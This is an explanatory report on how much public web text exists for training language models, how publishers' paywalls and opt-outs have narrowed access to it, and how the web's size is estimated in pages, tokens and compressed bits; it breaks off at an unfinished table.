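# Estimating how much public text is available for training language models, and how much has been closed off

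## Deciding what to count: text that exists, is public, can be downloaded or may be used

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on one. Developers build such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text, most of it copied from the public internet. Published figures often don't distinguish between how much of that text exists and how much of it a developer can still get.

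The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so an 800-word news article is roughly 1,000 tokens. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole dataset. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token, so developers can use far more text than any staff could read.

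Forecasters of AI progress care how much text is available because models have improved largely by using more parameters, computing power and text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, treats text as an input that could run short even while the supply of chips keeps growing. It relies on an empirical rule that the best dataset size grows roughly with the square root of the computing power spent on training, so a hundred times the computing power calls for about ten times the text. Nicola Jones, in a December 2024 feature for Nature, reported that training sets had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to tens of trillions of tokens, while usable text online was growing by less than 10 percent a year. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would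 stall the growth of AI systems.

### Crawlers and the archives made from them

Text reaches a training set through a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and saves copies of them. Search engines run crawlers to build their indexes, and the pages in those indexes make up the indexed web. Most researchers cannot afford to run their own. Common Crawl, a small American non-profit founded by a former Google employee in 2007, crawls the web for them and gives the results away. Its blog lists a new archive almost every month, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages.

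Much of the open work on language models uses this archive. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation (Baack 2024), found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had some version of it in their pretraining data. Developers train on filtered versions because the raw files are full of menus, error messages, duplicates and pornography. Google's C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", was for years the most familiar of these. RefinedWeb was filtered and deduplicated more heavily, and reached about 5 trillion tokens. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, adds sources such as scientific papers and books to the filtered web pages. FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face, draws on many years of crawls.

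None of these is a copy of the web, although news reports sometimes describe models as trained on "the entire internet". Common Crawl collects only a sample. It keeps a list of known addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023), favours sites that many other sites link to, and stops at a limit set in advance. It never copies a whole site. The engineer who runs the crawl told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses he knows exist, and that he understands the size of the web less every year.

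### Stock and flow

Every figure for an amount of text is either a stock, meaning all the text of some kind that exists at one moment, or a flow, meaning what people add in a day or a year. A large flow can leave a much smaller stock when people don't keep most of the text. UC Berkeley's *Internet*, a chapter of a survey of the world's information in 2000, estimated that year's email at 11,285 to 20,350 terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), hundreds of times the 25 to 50 terabytes of all ordinary web pages. But people kept only about one message in 17, and live chat mostly left no record.

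The amount of text uploaded in a year is easy to confuse with the amount accumulated on the web, because some of the estimates are similar. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, across all platforms and including private messages. They also estimate that the indexed web, which includes everything search engines had accumulated, held about 510 trillion tokens that year.

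*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monthly crawl of 2.14 billion pages, of which 0.7 billion were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. Twelve such crawls would yield 25.7 billion page copies but only 8.4 billion new addresses, so adding up the monthly totals overstates the growth threefold. Even the 8.4 billion is not a count of new writing, because it includes old pages that the crawler found for the first time and excludes pages rewritten at their old addresses.

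### Four quantities under one name

Published work uses "the data" or "the supply" to mean at least four different things. The broadest is all text that exists, including private messages, office files and books that nobody has scanned. Public text is the part of this that anyone may read, perhaps for a fee. Accessible text is the part of public text that an outsider can download now without paying, logging in or getting past a block. The fourth is permitted text, whose owners agree to its use for training.

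The best-known estimates match these four categories only roughly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole internet, including closed platforms and messaging apps, contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text. This approximates the text that exists, except for text that never went online. Their estimate for the indexed web approximates public text, though search engines may list articles that only subscribers can read in full. They put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens. Anyone can download all of it, but it includes old copies of pages that have since closed and omits open pages that the crawler never sampled. They don't estimate how much text may be used for training.

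The term "deep web" also causes confusion because its meaning has changed. In 2000, UC Berkeley used it for databases and pages generated on request, 550 billion documents in all, and reported that 95 percent of this material was open to the public. Its largest holdings included climate records and NASA data. Villalobos and colleagues use the term for whatever search engines cannot reach, and its largest components are now platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Applying the old ratio (a deep web 400 to 550 times the size of the surface) to training text would therefore count climate records and other data as prose. Below, "deep web" means pages and messages that search engines cannot reach, mostly on closed platforms.

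One article can illustrate all four categories. Suppose a newspaper published it on a free website in 2015, put its whole archive behind a paywall in 2020, and in 2023 added a line to its robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit.

| Quantity | The article in 2015 | The article now |
|---|---|---|
| Text that exists | Counts | Counts |
| Public text | Counts | Counts, since anyone may subscribe |
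| Accessible pool | Counts | Does not count |
| Permitted text | Depends on how one reads silence | Counts only for a company with a licence |

The entry for permitted text in 2015 is the hardest to fill in, because the newspaper had neither agreed to AI training nor refused it. If silence counts as consent, the pool of permitted text was nearly as large as the accessible pool in 2015 and has shrunk with each refusal since. If owners have to say yes, it has always been small, but it has grown as publishers have begun to sell licences.

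Publishers hold the stricter view, that text may be used only with its owner's permission. Digital Content Next, a trade body for American online publishers, wrote to Common Crawl in 2026 that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Common Crawl instead lets owners opt out, and keeps a public registry of those who have asked it not to crawl their sites. A single entry there covers more than 900 news websites. Some publishers have gone to court and others have signed contracts, and *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of both. Anyone estimating the amount of permitted text therefore has to specify whether text counts as permitted unless its owner objects, or only if its owner agrees.

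Each of the four quantities is a subset of the one before it only for someone without a licence. A company that has bought access to a newspaper's archive, for example, may train on articles that no outsider can download.

### Copies already held

The table leaves out copies made before access was restricted. If a crawler saved the article in 2015, the 2020 paywall did not affect that copy. Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organisation does not go behind paywalls and cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but does not change the old files. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that New York Times articles were still available in the archive after Common Crawl had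 agreed to remove them, and publishers have since demanded outright deletion.

An article may be closed at its source and still be free to download elsewhere without its owner's permission. Publishers want Common Crawl to tell its users that they may not use its stored text for AI, according to the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* (April 2026). Even if Common Crawl complied, developers who had already downloaded the files would still have them.

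Suppose the newspaper starts 2015 with 100,000 articles and adds 10,000 a year, each 1,000 tokens long. The archive holds 150 million tokens when the paywall goes up at the start of 2020 and 220 million by the end of 2026.

The newspaper's stock of text has thus grown by 47 percent since the paywall, while the part of it in the accessible pool has fallen from 150 million tokens to none. The claim that the supply has shrunk is therefore true of the accessible pool but false of the stock. A developer that copied the site in late 2019 still has its 150 million tokens, but it lacks the 70 million written since, and so has none of the paper's reporting since 2020. A developer that starts today gets nothing from the site itself and, from Common Crawl, only whatever sample the crawler happened to take.

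Common Crawl's October archive fell from 2.61 billion pages in 2025 to 2.16 billion in 2026, a drop of 17 percent. This drop cannot by itself show that less text is open, because Common Crawl limits the size of its own crawls. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would mostly bring in lower-ranked pages and more junk. Websites refusing to be crawled may also have contributed to the drop.

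### From 2.1 billion pages to the revision of 2024

Early counts of the web made little use of these distinctions, since they covered the pages that a crawler or search engine could reach. A 1998 comparison of search engines gave a figure of at least 320 million pages, according to a BBC report quoted by Hypertextbook, a collection of published figures. In July 2000 the company Cyveillance announced that the web had 2.1 billion unique, publicly available pages and was growing by 7 million a day, according to BetaNews' *The Internet Is, Like, Really Big Now* (2000). At that rate the web would double in 300 days.

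Cyveillance examined pages and their links and tracked how often it found unique addresses. According to ClickZ's *The Web*, it found an average page size of 10,060 bytes. The countable web of 2000 came to about 21 terabytes, most of it formatting code. UC Berkeley counted 40 percent of a page as text, which leaves about 8.4 terabytes, or about 2.1 trillion tokens at four bytes each. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about seven times that amount.

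By 2022, researchers had moved from estimating the size of the web to asking whether it held enough text for training. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Training on a text does not use it up, so "exhaust" here means that a single training set would be as large as the stock of text.

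Two years later, much the same team moved the date when high-quality text would run out to around 2028. The 2022 estimate of high-quality text was about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could serve at least as well, and Villalobos and colleagues raised the figure fivefold. Other experiments showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which added a further factor of two to five. Together, the two changes raise the 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, not far from the new estimate of about 300 trillion.

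Almost all of that increase came from the researchers changing their minds about which text is worth training on and how many times a model can usefully train on it, rather than from new writing. Their calculation still starts from the number of pages in Google's index and doesn't subtract pages that block crawlers.

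## Choosing the unit: bytes, tokens and bits of information

An average web page holds about 7,000 bytes of readable text, but the file a browser downloads to display it is 10 to 20 times larger. Confusing the two can throw off an estimate of the web's text by a factor of ten. Published figures also use words, tokens and bits, each suited to a different purpose.

A byte is eight bits and stores one letter, digit or space of English. An average web page contains about 7,000 bytes of text, according to Villalobos and colleagues, who calculated the figure from Common Crawl's statistics and give a 95 percent interval of 6,100 to 8,200 bytes. The rest of the file is HTML (the code that lays out the page), scripts and other material that people don't read. The text on an average page has almost doubled since the counts made in 2000, while the whole page has grown 7- to 14-fold.

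| Unit | One average web page | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes of the whole page | 70,000 to 140,000 | Storage and download costs |
| Bytes of plain text | 7,000 | Adding up text from different sources |
| Words | About 1,400 | Comparisons with books and human reading |
| Tokens | About 1,750 | Comparisons with training sets |
| Bits after compression | About 7,000 | Measuring how much of the text is unpredictable |

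The figures for words and tokens assume English text. The last row assumes one bit per character, for reasons given below.

Words are the most familiar unit but a poor one for the whole web. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, and computer code has no clear words. Tokens avoid this problem because a program, the tokenizer, defines them. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. A common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

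Different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. Villalobos and colleagues use 4 bytes per token, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 5, so the average page could hold from 1,400 to 3,500 tokens. They still prefer tokens to bytes because counts vary little between common tokenizers, while the stored size of a text can vary by orders of magnitude depending on compression.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

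Compression leaves out whatever the reader could have predicted. The smallest size a text can be compressed to therefore measures how much of it is unpredictable, and the same mathematics applies to training a language model.

If a model gives the next token probability p, the token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) points out that doubling the probability of the token that actually comes next lowers its surprisal by exactly one bit.

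Entropy is the average surprisal when the predictor knows the true probabilities p:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Cross-entropy is the average surprisal when the text follows p but the predictor uses its own probabilities, q:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Suppose the letter q in some collection of text is followed by u 90 percent of the time and by a space 10 percent of the time. The entropy of the character after q is then 0.47 bits. A predictor that assigns each option a probability of 50 percent has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Cross-entropy is never lower than entropy, and the difference, here 0.53 bits, is due to the predictor's incorrect probabilities.

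Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so researchers measure cross-entropy on a long sample. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) Σ log₂ q(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this is the quantity pretraining reduces. Multiplied by T, it gives the length in bits of the shortest file that a compressor using that model could make from the text.

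For long texts, a technique called arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of this length in practice. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each possible next token, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. It keeps the segment for the token that actually comes next, divides that segment in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last segment is 1/64 wide, and specifying a number inside it takes about 6 bits, the sum of the three surprisals (1 + 2 + 3). The decoder runs the same model to work out the same segments, and recovers each token by checking which segment contains the number.

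### How many bits English needs

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the classic estimate of the entropy of English by asking people to guess a text one character at a time. Mahoney's *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, a description of his dissertation project around 2000, reports that Shannon's subjects were right on the first guess about 80 percent of the time and on the second about 7 percent. From such results Shannon calculated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The range is wide because the number of guesses shows how people ranked the characters but not how probable they thought each one was.

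In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King tried to narrow the range by having people bet on the next character and concluded that the entropy was at most 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, considers this too high, because people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events. He simulated Shannon's game with computer models whose probabilities he knew and arrived at about 1 bit. All these figures are for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Punctuation and capitals add about a quarter of a bit.

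Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, has promoted compression as a measure of AI since the 1990s. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), he argued that filling in the end of "Roses are ___" seems to require the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?" At the time, no program had compressed text to as little as 1.3 bits per character.

In 2006 Mahoney started a public contest, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which he still maintains. Entrants compress a file called enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. Counting the program prevents entrants from storing the text in it and submitting an empty file.

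The common tool gzip, which mainly looks for repeated strings, reduces enwik9 to 323 million bytes, or 2.6 bits per byte. In March 2026 the leader was nncp, a neural network program, with 107.3 million bytes, or 0.858 bits per byte. In September, He took second place with an entry of 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.843 bits per byte. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen programs that combine several methods had beaten that score by late November.

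He's program is a small language model that predicts each token, encodes it, and then adjusts its parameters. The decoder repeats the same learning in the same order, so the only parameters the compressed file has to include are the starting ones, which take up 4.33 million bytes. Compressing the original file takes about a week on two of Nvidia's B200 chips. A related contest, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, uses the same original file but limits entrants to about 50 hours and 10 gigabytes of memory. Its record, set in September 2024, was 110.8 million bytes, so these limits add about 5 percent to the compressed size.

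These results don't settle the entropy of English, because enwik9 mixes prose with tags, which are easy to compress, and user IDs, which are hard to compress. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, warns that nobody knows whether the winning programs have learned syntax and meaning or just formatting. But 0.84 is well inside Shannon's range, and two very different methods both give roughly one bit per character of English. That is accurate enough for an estimate of the whole web, where the amount of text is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction.

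### The indexed web in bits

At 4 bytes per token, the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens come to about 2,040 terabytes of plain text, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bits before compression. If each character takes up one byte but carries only one bit of information, the same text would compress to 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 255 terabytes. The 95 percent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens corresponds to between 0.5 × 10¹⁵ and 8.4 × 10¹⁵ compressed bits.

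| Body of text | Tokens | Plain text | Raw bits | Bits at one per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set of Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 60 terabytes | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 520 terabytes | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 2,040 terabytes | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Whole internet, with private messages | 3,100 trillion | 12,400 terabytes | 9.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

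The last column still overstates the information in each of these, because it counts every character at the full rate, including those in text that appears elsewhere. The first copy of an 800-word news article, about 4,000 characters long, takes about 4,000 bits. If a second site publishes the same article, a compressor that already has the first copy only has to record its position and length. The position takes 51 bits to specify among 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, and the length takes about 12 more. The second copy therefore adds about 63 bits, less than 2 percent of the first.

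A paraphrase takes more bits to store than a copy but far fewer than new text. Mahoney observes that if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence expressing a given idea, choosing one takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). If the article has 40 sentences and a rival newspaper rewrites all of them, the new wording adds about 400 bits, a tenth of what the original needed. This assumes a compressor that can detect that the two articles make the same points in the same order. No existing program comes near this on the scale of the web, so the calculation gives only a lower limit on the bits needed.

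The contest results show the same effect on a small scale. nncp uses 1.19 bits per byte on the first 100 million bytes of enwik9 and an average of 0.85 on the whole billion, which implies about 0.82 for the remaining 900 million. Some of the later articles may be easier to compress, but the predictor also has more earlier text to learn from. A compressor for the indexed web would have a further advantage because it could include a far better model. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each take up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is 2,000 times the size of a one-gigabyte file but would add less than 1 percent to the 2 × 10¹⁵ bits for the indexed web.

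The more common duplicates and paraphrases are, the more they reduce the total, but no one has measured how common paraphrases are across the whole web. Even an exact compressed size would only be an upper limit on the information in the text, because there is provably no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given text. Mahoney gives the example of a billion zeros encrypted with the password "foobar". A very short program can generate the result, but to anyone without the password it looks like random noise that no compressor can shrink.

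Bits are also a poor measure of a text's value for training. A list of random passwords has high entropy but would teach a model nothing. A tenth explanation of long division adds few bits, but may still help a model that learned little from the first nine. Developers therefore plan training runs in tokens, while compressed bits are better for estimating how much distinct knowledge the text could contain.

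### Mahoney's billion bits per person

Mahoney has used compressed bits to compare the text on the internet with what people know. He estimates that one person knows about 10⁹ bits. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that a machine with that much memory would pass his test of artificial intelligence within 50 years, though he didn't explain how he got the number. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated human long-term memory at about 10⁹ bits too, from the rates at which people learn and forget. Mahoney himself argues that people who spend several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening process about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, which is 10⁹ bits at one bit per character.

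The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Turing gave no derivation, and Mahoney's gigabyte measures the language that passes through a person's mind, most of which nobody remembers word for word. The brain's physical capacity also suggests a much higher number. *The Jaguar Supercomputer*, Luke's 2009 post to the SL4 mailing list, quotes Mahoney as contrasting Landauer's figure with the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses. In a simple model of associative memory, each synapse can hold about 0.15 bits, for a total of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, which would be 150,000 times Landauer's estimate. Luke replied that the lower figure might still be the relevant one, because it comes from measuring what goes into and out of a person. That seems right for a comparison with text, since people can write down only what they can recall.

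On this accounting, the indexed web's 2 × 10¹⁵ bits equal the knowledge of about 2 million people. The knowledge of the world's roughly 8 billion people adds up to 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or 4,000 times as much. The indexed web holds about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, for each person alive.

But most of what any person knows, other people know too, so adding up 8 billion memories counts shared knowledge many times. If 99 percent of each person's knowledge were shared (a figure chosen only for illustration), the distinct remainder would be 8 × 10¹⁶ bits, still 40 times the indexed web before removing the web's own duplicates. The conclusion that most personal knowledge is not in public text therefore holds unless the unshared part is well below 1 percent or Landauer's estimate is far too high.

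Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls estimating in 2013 that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, mostly for collecting 10⁹ bits of knowledge from each person "as fast as we can speak or type". That is roughly $140,000 for each of the 7 billion or so people alive then. At 150 words a minute and one bit per character, dictating 10⁹ bits takes about 22,000 hours, so the estimate amounts to paying everyone around $6 an hour to talk full-time for about eleven years. AI developers have instead used what people had already written, which is cheaper. Models trained this way now do much of the work of software engineers, which suggests that much of what such jobs require was already shared and published, or that models could learn it by practice.

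Earlier, for his dissertation, Mahoney compared the size and performance of more than 30 published language models and extrapolated to human performance. He concluded that a model would need between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. Llama 3 was trained on about 6 × 10¹³ characters, 6,000 times the top of that range. Part of the gap comes from different aims, since Llama 3 learned many languages and far more facts than any one person knows. The rest is because current models learn less efficiently than people, who become fluent on a tiny fraction of the text.

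### Common errors in conversion

A byte is eight bits, but the abbreviations for the two units differ only in a capital letter. Mahoney's "1 Gb" per person is a gigabit, while enwik9 is 1 GB, a gigabyte. The two are easy to confuse because a gigabyte of English compresses to roughly a gigabit. Misreading his figure as a gigabyte of knowledge per person raises the total for humanity from 8 × 10¹⁸ bits to 6.4 × 10¹⁹.

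Comparing raw totals with compressed ones causes a similar mistake. Dividing the web's 1.6 × 10¹⁶ raw bits by 10⁹ compressed bits per person gives 16 million people, but measuring both the same way gives 2 million.

Comparing language models' reported losses with the results above requires converting nats to bits and tokens to characters. Researchers usually calculate losses with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), and average them over tokens. A loss of 2 nats per token is 2.9 bits per token, or about 0.72 bits per character of English at about four characters per token. Misreading it as 2 bits per character would make the model seem no better than bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program that reduces enwik9 to 254 million bytes. Losses per token also can't be compared between models with different tokenizers, because a longer token contains more text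 to predict, but losses in bits per byte can.

The rule of 4 bytes per token fits English but can be far off for other languages. A tokenizer with a vocabulary built mostly from English has few long tokens for Hindi or Thai, so it splits words in those languages into many small pieces. Most characters in those scripts also take three bytes each in UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text. For a terabyte of Hindi, the English ratio gives 250 billion tokens, but at 2 bytes per token the count would be 500 billion. One bit per character is also unreliable as a general rule, since a single Chinese character often carries as much meaning as an English word.

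Converting from bytes to tokens and back can also exaggerate the uncertainty. Villalobos and colleagues calculated the web's tokens from its bytes, so their interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens already includes the uncertainty about bytes per token. Multiplying by the same 4 bytes per token recovers the bytes, while applying the range of 2 to 5 would count that uncertainty twice.

The number of tokens in a dataset can differ from the number a model processes during training. A developer that runs four epochs, or complete passes, over 10 trillion tokens can truthfully report training on 40 trillion, but only the 10 trillion should be compared with the stock of text.

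## Counting the indexed web from search results and crawls

The web has no definite number of pages, because servers can generate new ones on request. The Stanford NLP Group's *Index size and estimation* gives the example of Yahoo, whose server returned a valid page with an error notice for any made-up address. VentureBeat's *How do you run 100 billion web searches a month?* reports that Google knew of a trillion addresses in 2008 and 30 trillion in 2013. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* puts the number at 130 trillion by 2016. Google doesn't index most of these addresses. Estimates of the web's text therefore start from the size of Google's index, which is finite and which outsiders can infer from search results.

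### Inferring the index from result counts

Villalobos and colleagues took their method from van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, who had applied it to Google and Bing almost daily since March 2006. It needs a sample of web pages small enough to count completely. Van den Bosch and colleagues used 531,624 pages from DMOZ, a web directory whose entries people selected by hand. The word "the" appeared on 359,419 of these pages, or 67.6 percent. If the word is equally common in Google's index, then

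index size = results Google reports for the word ÷ share of sample pages containing it

Suppose Google reports 170 billion results for "the". Dividing by 0.676 gives an index of 251 billion pages.

An estimate based on a single word could be wrong because that word may be unusually common in the sample. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with other words, which they call pivot words. They ranked all the words by frequency and picked 28 at ever wider intervals down the list. Random selection would have yielded mostly very rare words, because half of the distinct words in a collection often occur only once. "Basketball" was on 5,183 pages of their sample and "illini", the name of a university's sports teams, on only 86. If Google reported 2 billion results for "basketball" and 60 million for "illini", the implied index sizes would be 205 billion and 371 billion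 pages. With the estimate from "the" included, the mean would be 276 billion and the median 251 billion.

Villalobos and colleagues used 100 pivot words. They took the word frequencies from RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset made from Common Crawl, and the result counts from Google's Custom Search API, which lets programs send searches. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages and a mean of 330 billion. The mean was higher because the estimates were roughly log-normal (their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve), so a few very high values pulled it up.

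The 95 percent interval, from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages, reflects how much the single-word estimates differ. If the words' errors were independent, 100 words would be enough to estimate the median to within about 20 percent. But a bias in the sample or in Google's counts affects every word, and averaging can't remove it, so the wide interval is safer to use.

### From pages to tokens

The average text per page in Common Crawl rose from about 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. With the central values of 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, the calculation is

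250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median of 510 trillion comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each of the three quantities and multiplies them. If every quantity had a log-normal distribution centred on the value above, the median result would also be 440 trillion. But the intervals are lopsided. The top of the page interval is 4.8 times the central value, while the central value is only 2.5 times the bottom. A log-normal curve fitted only to the two ends would have its median at √(100 × 1,200), or 346 billion pages. The same calculation for the interval of 2 to 5 bytes per token gives a median of 3.2 instead of 4.

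Using these midpoints for all three quantities gives about 770 trillion tokens. The published 510 trillion lies between the two calculations, so it depends partly on how one fits a curve to a lopsided interval. The choice of curve matters little because the published interval, 130 to 2,100 trillion, spans a factor of 16. Nearly 90 percent of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number of pages, so measuring page length more accurately would hardly narrow the interval.

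The figure of 7,000 bytes per page is probably somewhat low for today's pages. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 5.85 tebibytes of compressed plain text for 2.16 billion pages, or about 3,000 bytes each. If gzip shrinks this text as much as it shrinks Wikipedia's, the average page holds about 9,200 bytes uncompressed. Short files compress less well than long ones, so the true figure is probably lower, perhaps close to the 2021 figure of 8,200 bytes.

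The complete files in Common Crawl's crawls averaged 186,000 bytes in May 2026, up from 112,000 in late 2020. Part of the increase comes from a change in the crawler, which used to cut off files at one mebibyte but has saved up to five mebibytes per file since March 2025, according to Common Crawl (2026).

Estimating the size of Common Crawl doesn't require a search engine. Its archives contained about 75 billion distinct addresses when Villalobos and colleagues wrote, and 75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 gives their estimate of 130 trillion tokens. The total number of saved pages was over 250 billion, because the crawler returns to the same addresses. The estimate for Google's index happens to be the same number, so the two are easy to confuse. In the talk *Common Crawl*, Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, gave totals for around the end of 2022 of 240 billion captured pages and 70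 billion unique addresses.

Common Crawl has grown since then. The May 2026 crawl added 668 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, and the June crawl added 479 million (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Including the 0.7 billion added in August, the average is about 0.6 billion new addresses per crawl. At that rate, with a crawl almost every month, the archive would have passed 90 billion addresses, or about 160 trillion tokens, by late 2026. This extrapolation is rough because the rate has varied a good deal, and a single crawl in the summer of 2021 added a billion new addresses.

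### Can the result counts be trusted?

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested their method on four collections whose size they knew. Its estimates were within 1.3 percent of the true size for a fresh sample of DMOZ pages, 3.6 percent for Wikipedia and 7 percent for a set of Reuters news reports. For a collection of New York Times articles, the estimate was 126 percent too high. Those articles averaged 837 words, compared with 478 for the DMOZ pages, and a longer document is more likely to contain any given word.

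The arithmetic works reasonably well when the sample resembles the collection and the counts are correct. Google's counts are the weaker of the two. Pandurang Nayak, who works on Google's search engine, testified at the US government's antitrust trial against Google that the index stores a list of pages for each word and that these lists are too long to read to the end (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). The number of results for a common word is therefore extrapolated from part of a list.

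Estimates of index size also change for reasons unrelated to the web. In the daily series of van den Bosch and colleagues, the estimate for Google peaked at 49.4 billion pages in December 2011. It rose from 1.96 billion on 24 November 2014 to 45.7 billion six weeks later. Estimates based on different pivot words broadly rose and fell together, which suggests that the swings came from Google's reporting rather than the choice of words. Of 24 changes to its search system that Google announced in those years, 20 coincided with a jump in the estimates.

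The series continued on de Kunder's website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*. Its last reading, from January 2025, was "at least 3.98 billion pages" for the search engines combined. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated 250 billion less than a year earlier. They attribute most of the gap between their result and the 2016 study to the source of the counts, since the API reported about twice as many results as Google's ordinary web page for the same words. But halving their estimate gives 125 billion, which is two and a half times the peak of the older series. The different samples and whatever Google changed after 2015 must account for the rest.

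Google's own statements support the higher figure. Google now says its Search index contains ["hundreds of billions of webpages"]. At the trial, the government's lawyer asked Nayak whether the index had held about 400 billion documents in 2020, and he answered, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe." That is weak confirmation, but the lawyer presumably had a source for the number, and 400 billion is well inside the interval given by Villalobos and colleagues. The bottom of their interval, 100 billion, looks too low if Google's wording is accurate.

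Google also says its index is well over 100 million gigabytes, but converting that size into tokens would overstate the amount of text. It works out to 250,000 bytes for each of 400 billion documents, far more than the plain text on a page. At 4 bytes per token, it would give 25,000 trillion tokens, about 50 times the estimate for the indexed web.

Google's index also leaves out part of the indexed web. Villalobos and colleagues expect the sizes of the two to agree within a factor of 2 to 5, but their interval doesn't explicitly include this margin. The only measurement of overlap is old but reassuring. In 2006, de Kunder found that Google's index lacked about 9 percent of the addresses in Microsoft's.

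### Language and page length

About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. For the web as a whole, a 2023 industry survey put the share at 58.8 percent, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet put it at around 20 percent. The share affects the estimated page count because most pivot words are English. If English pages make up 45 percent of the sample but only 20 percent of the index, "the" is rarer in the index than in the sample. Dividing by its frequency in the sample then underestimates the size of the index by a factor of 45/20, or 2.25.

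Villalobos and colleagues consider this factor and judge it too small to change their conclusions. But RefinedWeb, the sample they used for word frequencies, contains only English pages, so English pivot words strictly yield the number of English pages in the index. With 250 billion English pages, the whole index would have about 560 billion pages if 45 percent were in English, and 1,250 billion if 20 percent were.

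Page length introduces an error in the opposite direction. RefinedWeb keeps only the main text of a page. A thousand of its pages that Villalobos and colleagues examined averaged about 2,700 characters, while the average page in Common Crawl has 7,000 bytes, including menus and other surrounding text. Google may find a rare word in the text that RefinedWeb discards. With 2.6 times as much text on a page, the word could appear on up to 2.6 times as many pages, which would make the estimate from that word too high by the same factor. The effect is small for "the" because it is on most pages anyway. The two errors may roughly cancel, but nobody has checked this by repeating the count with a multilingual sample of complete pages.

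The following table shows what each alternative would do to the total, at 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token.

| Assumption | Pages in the index | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
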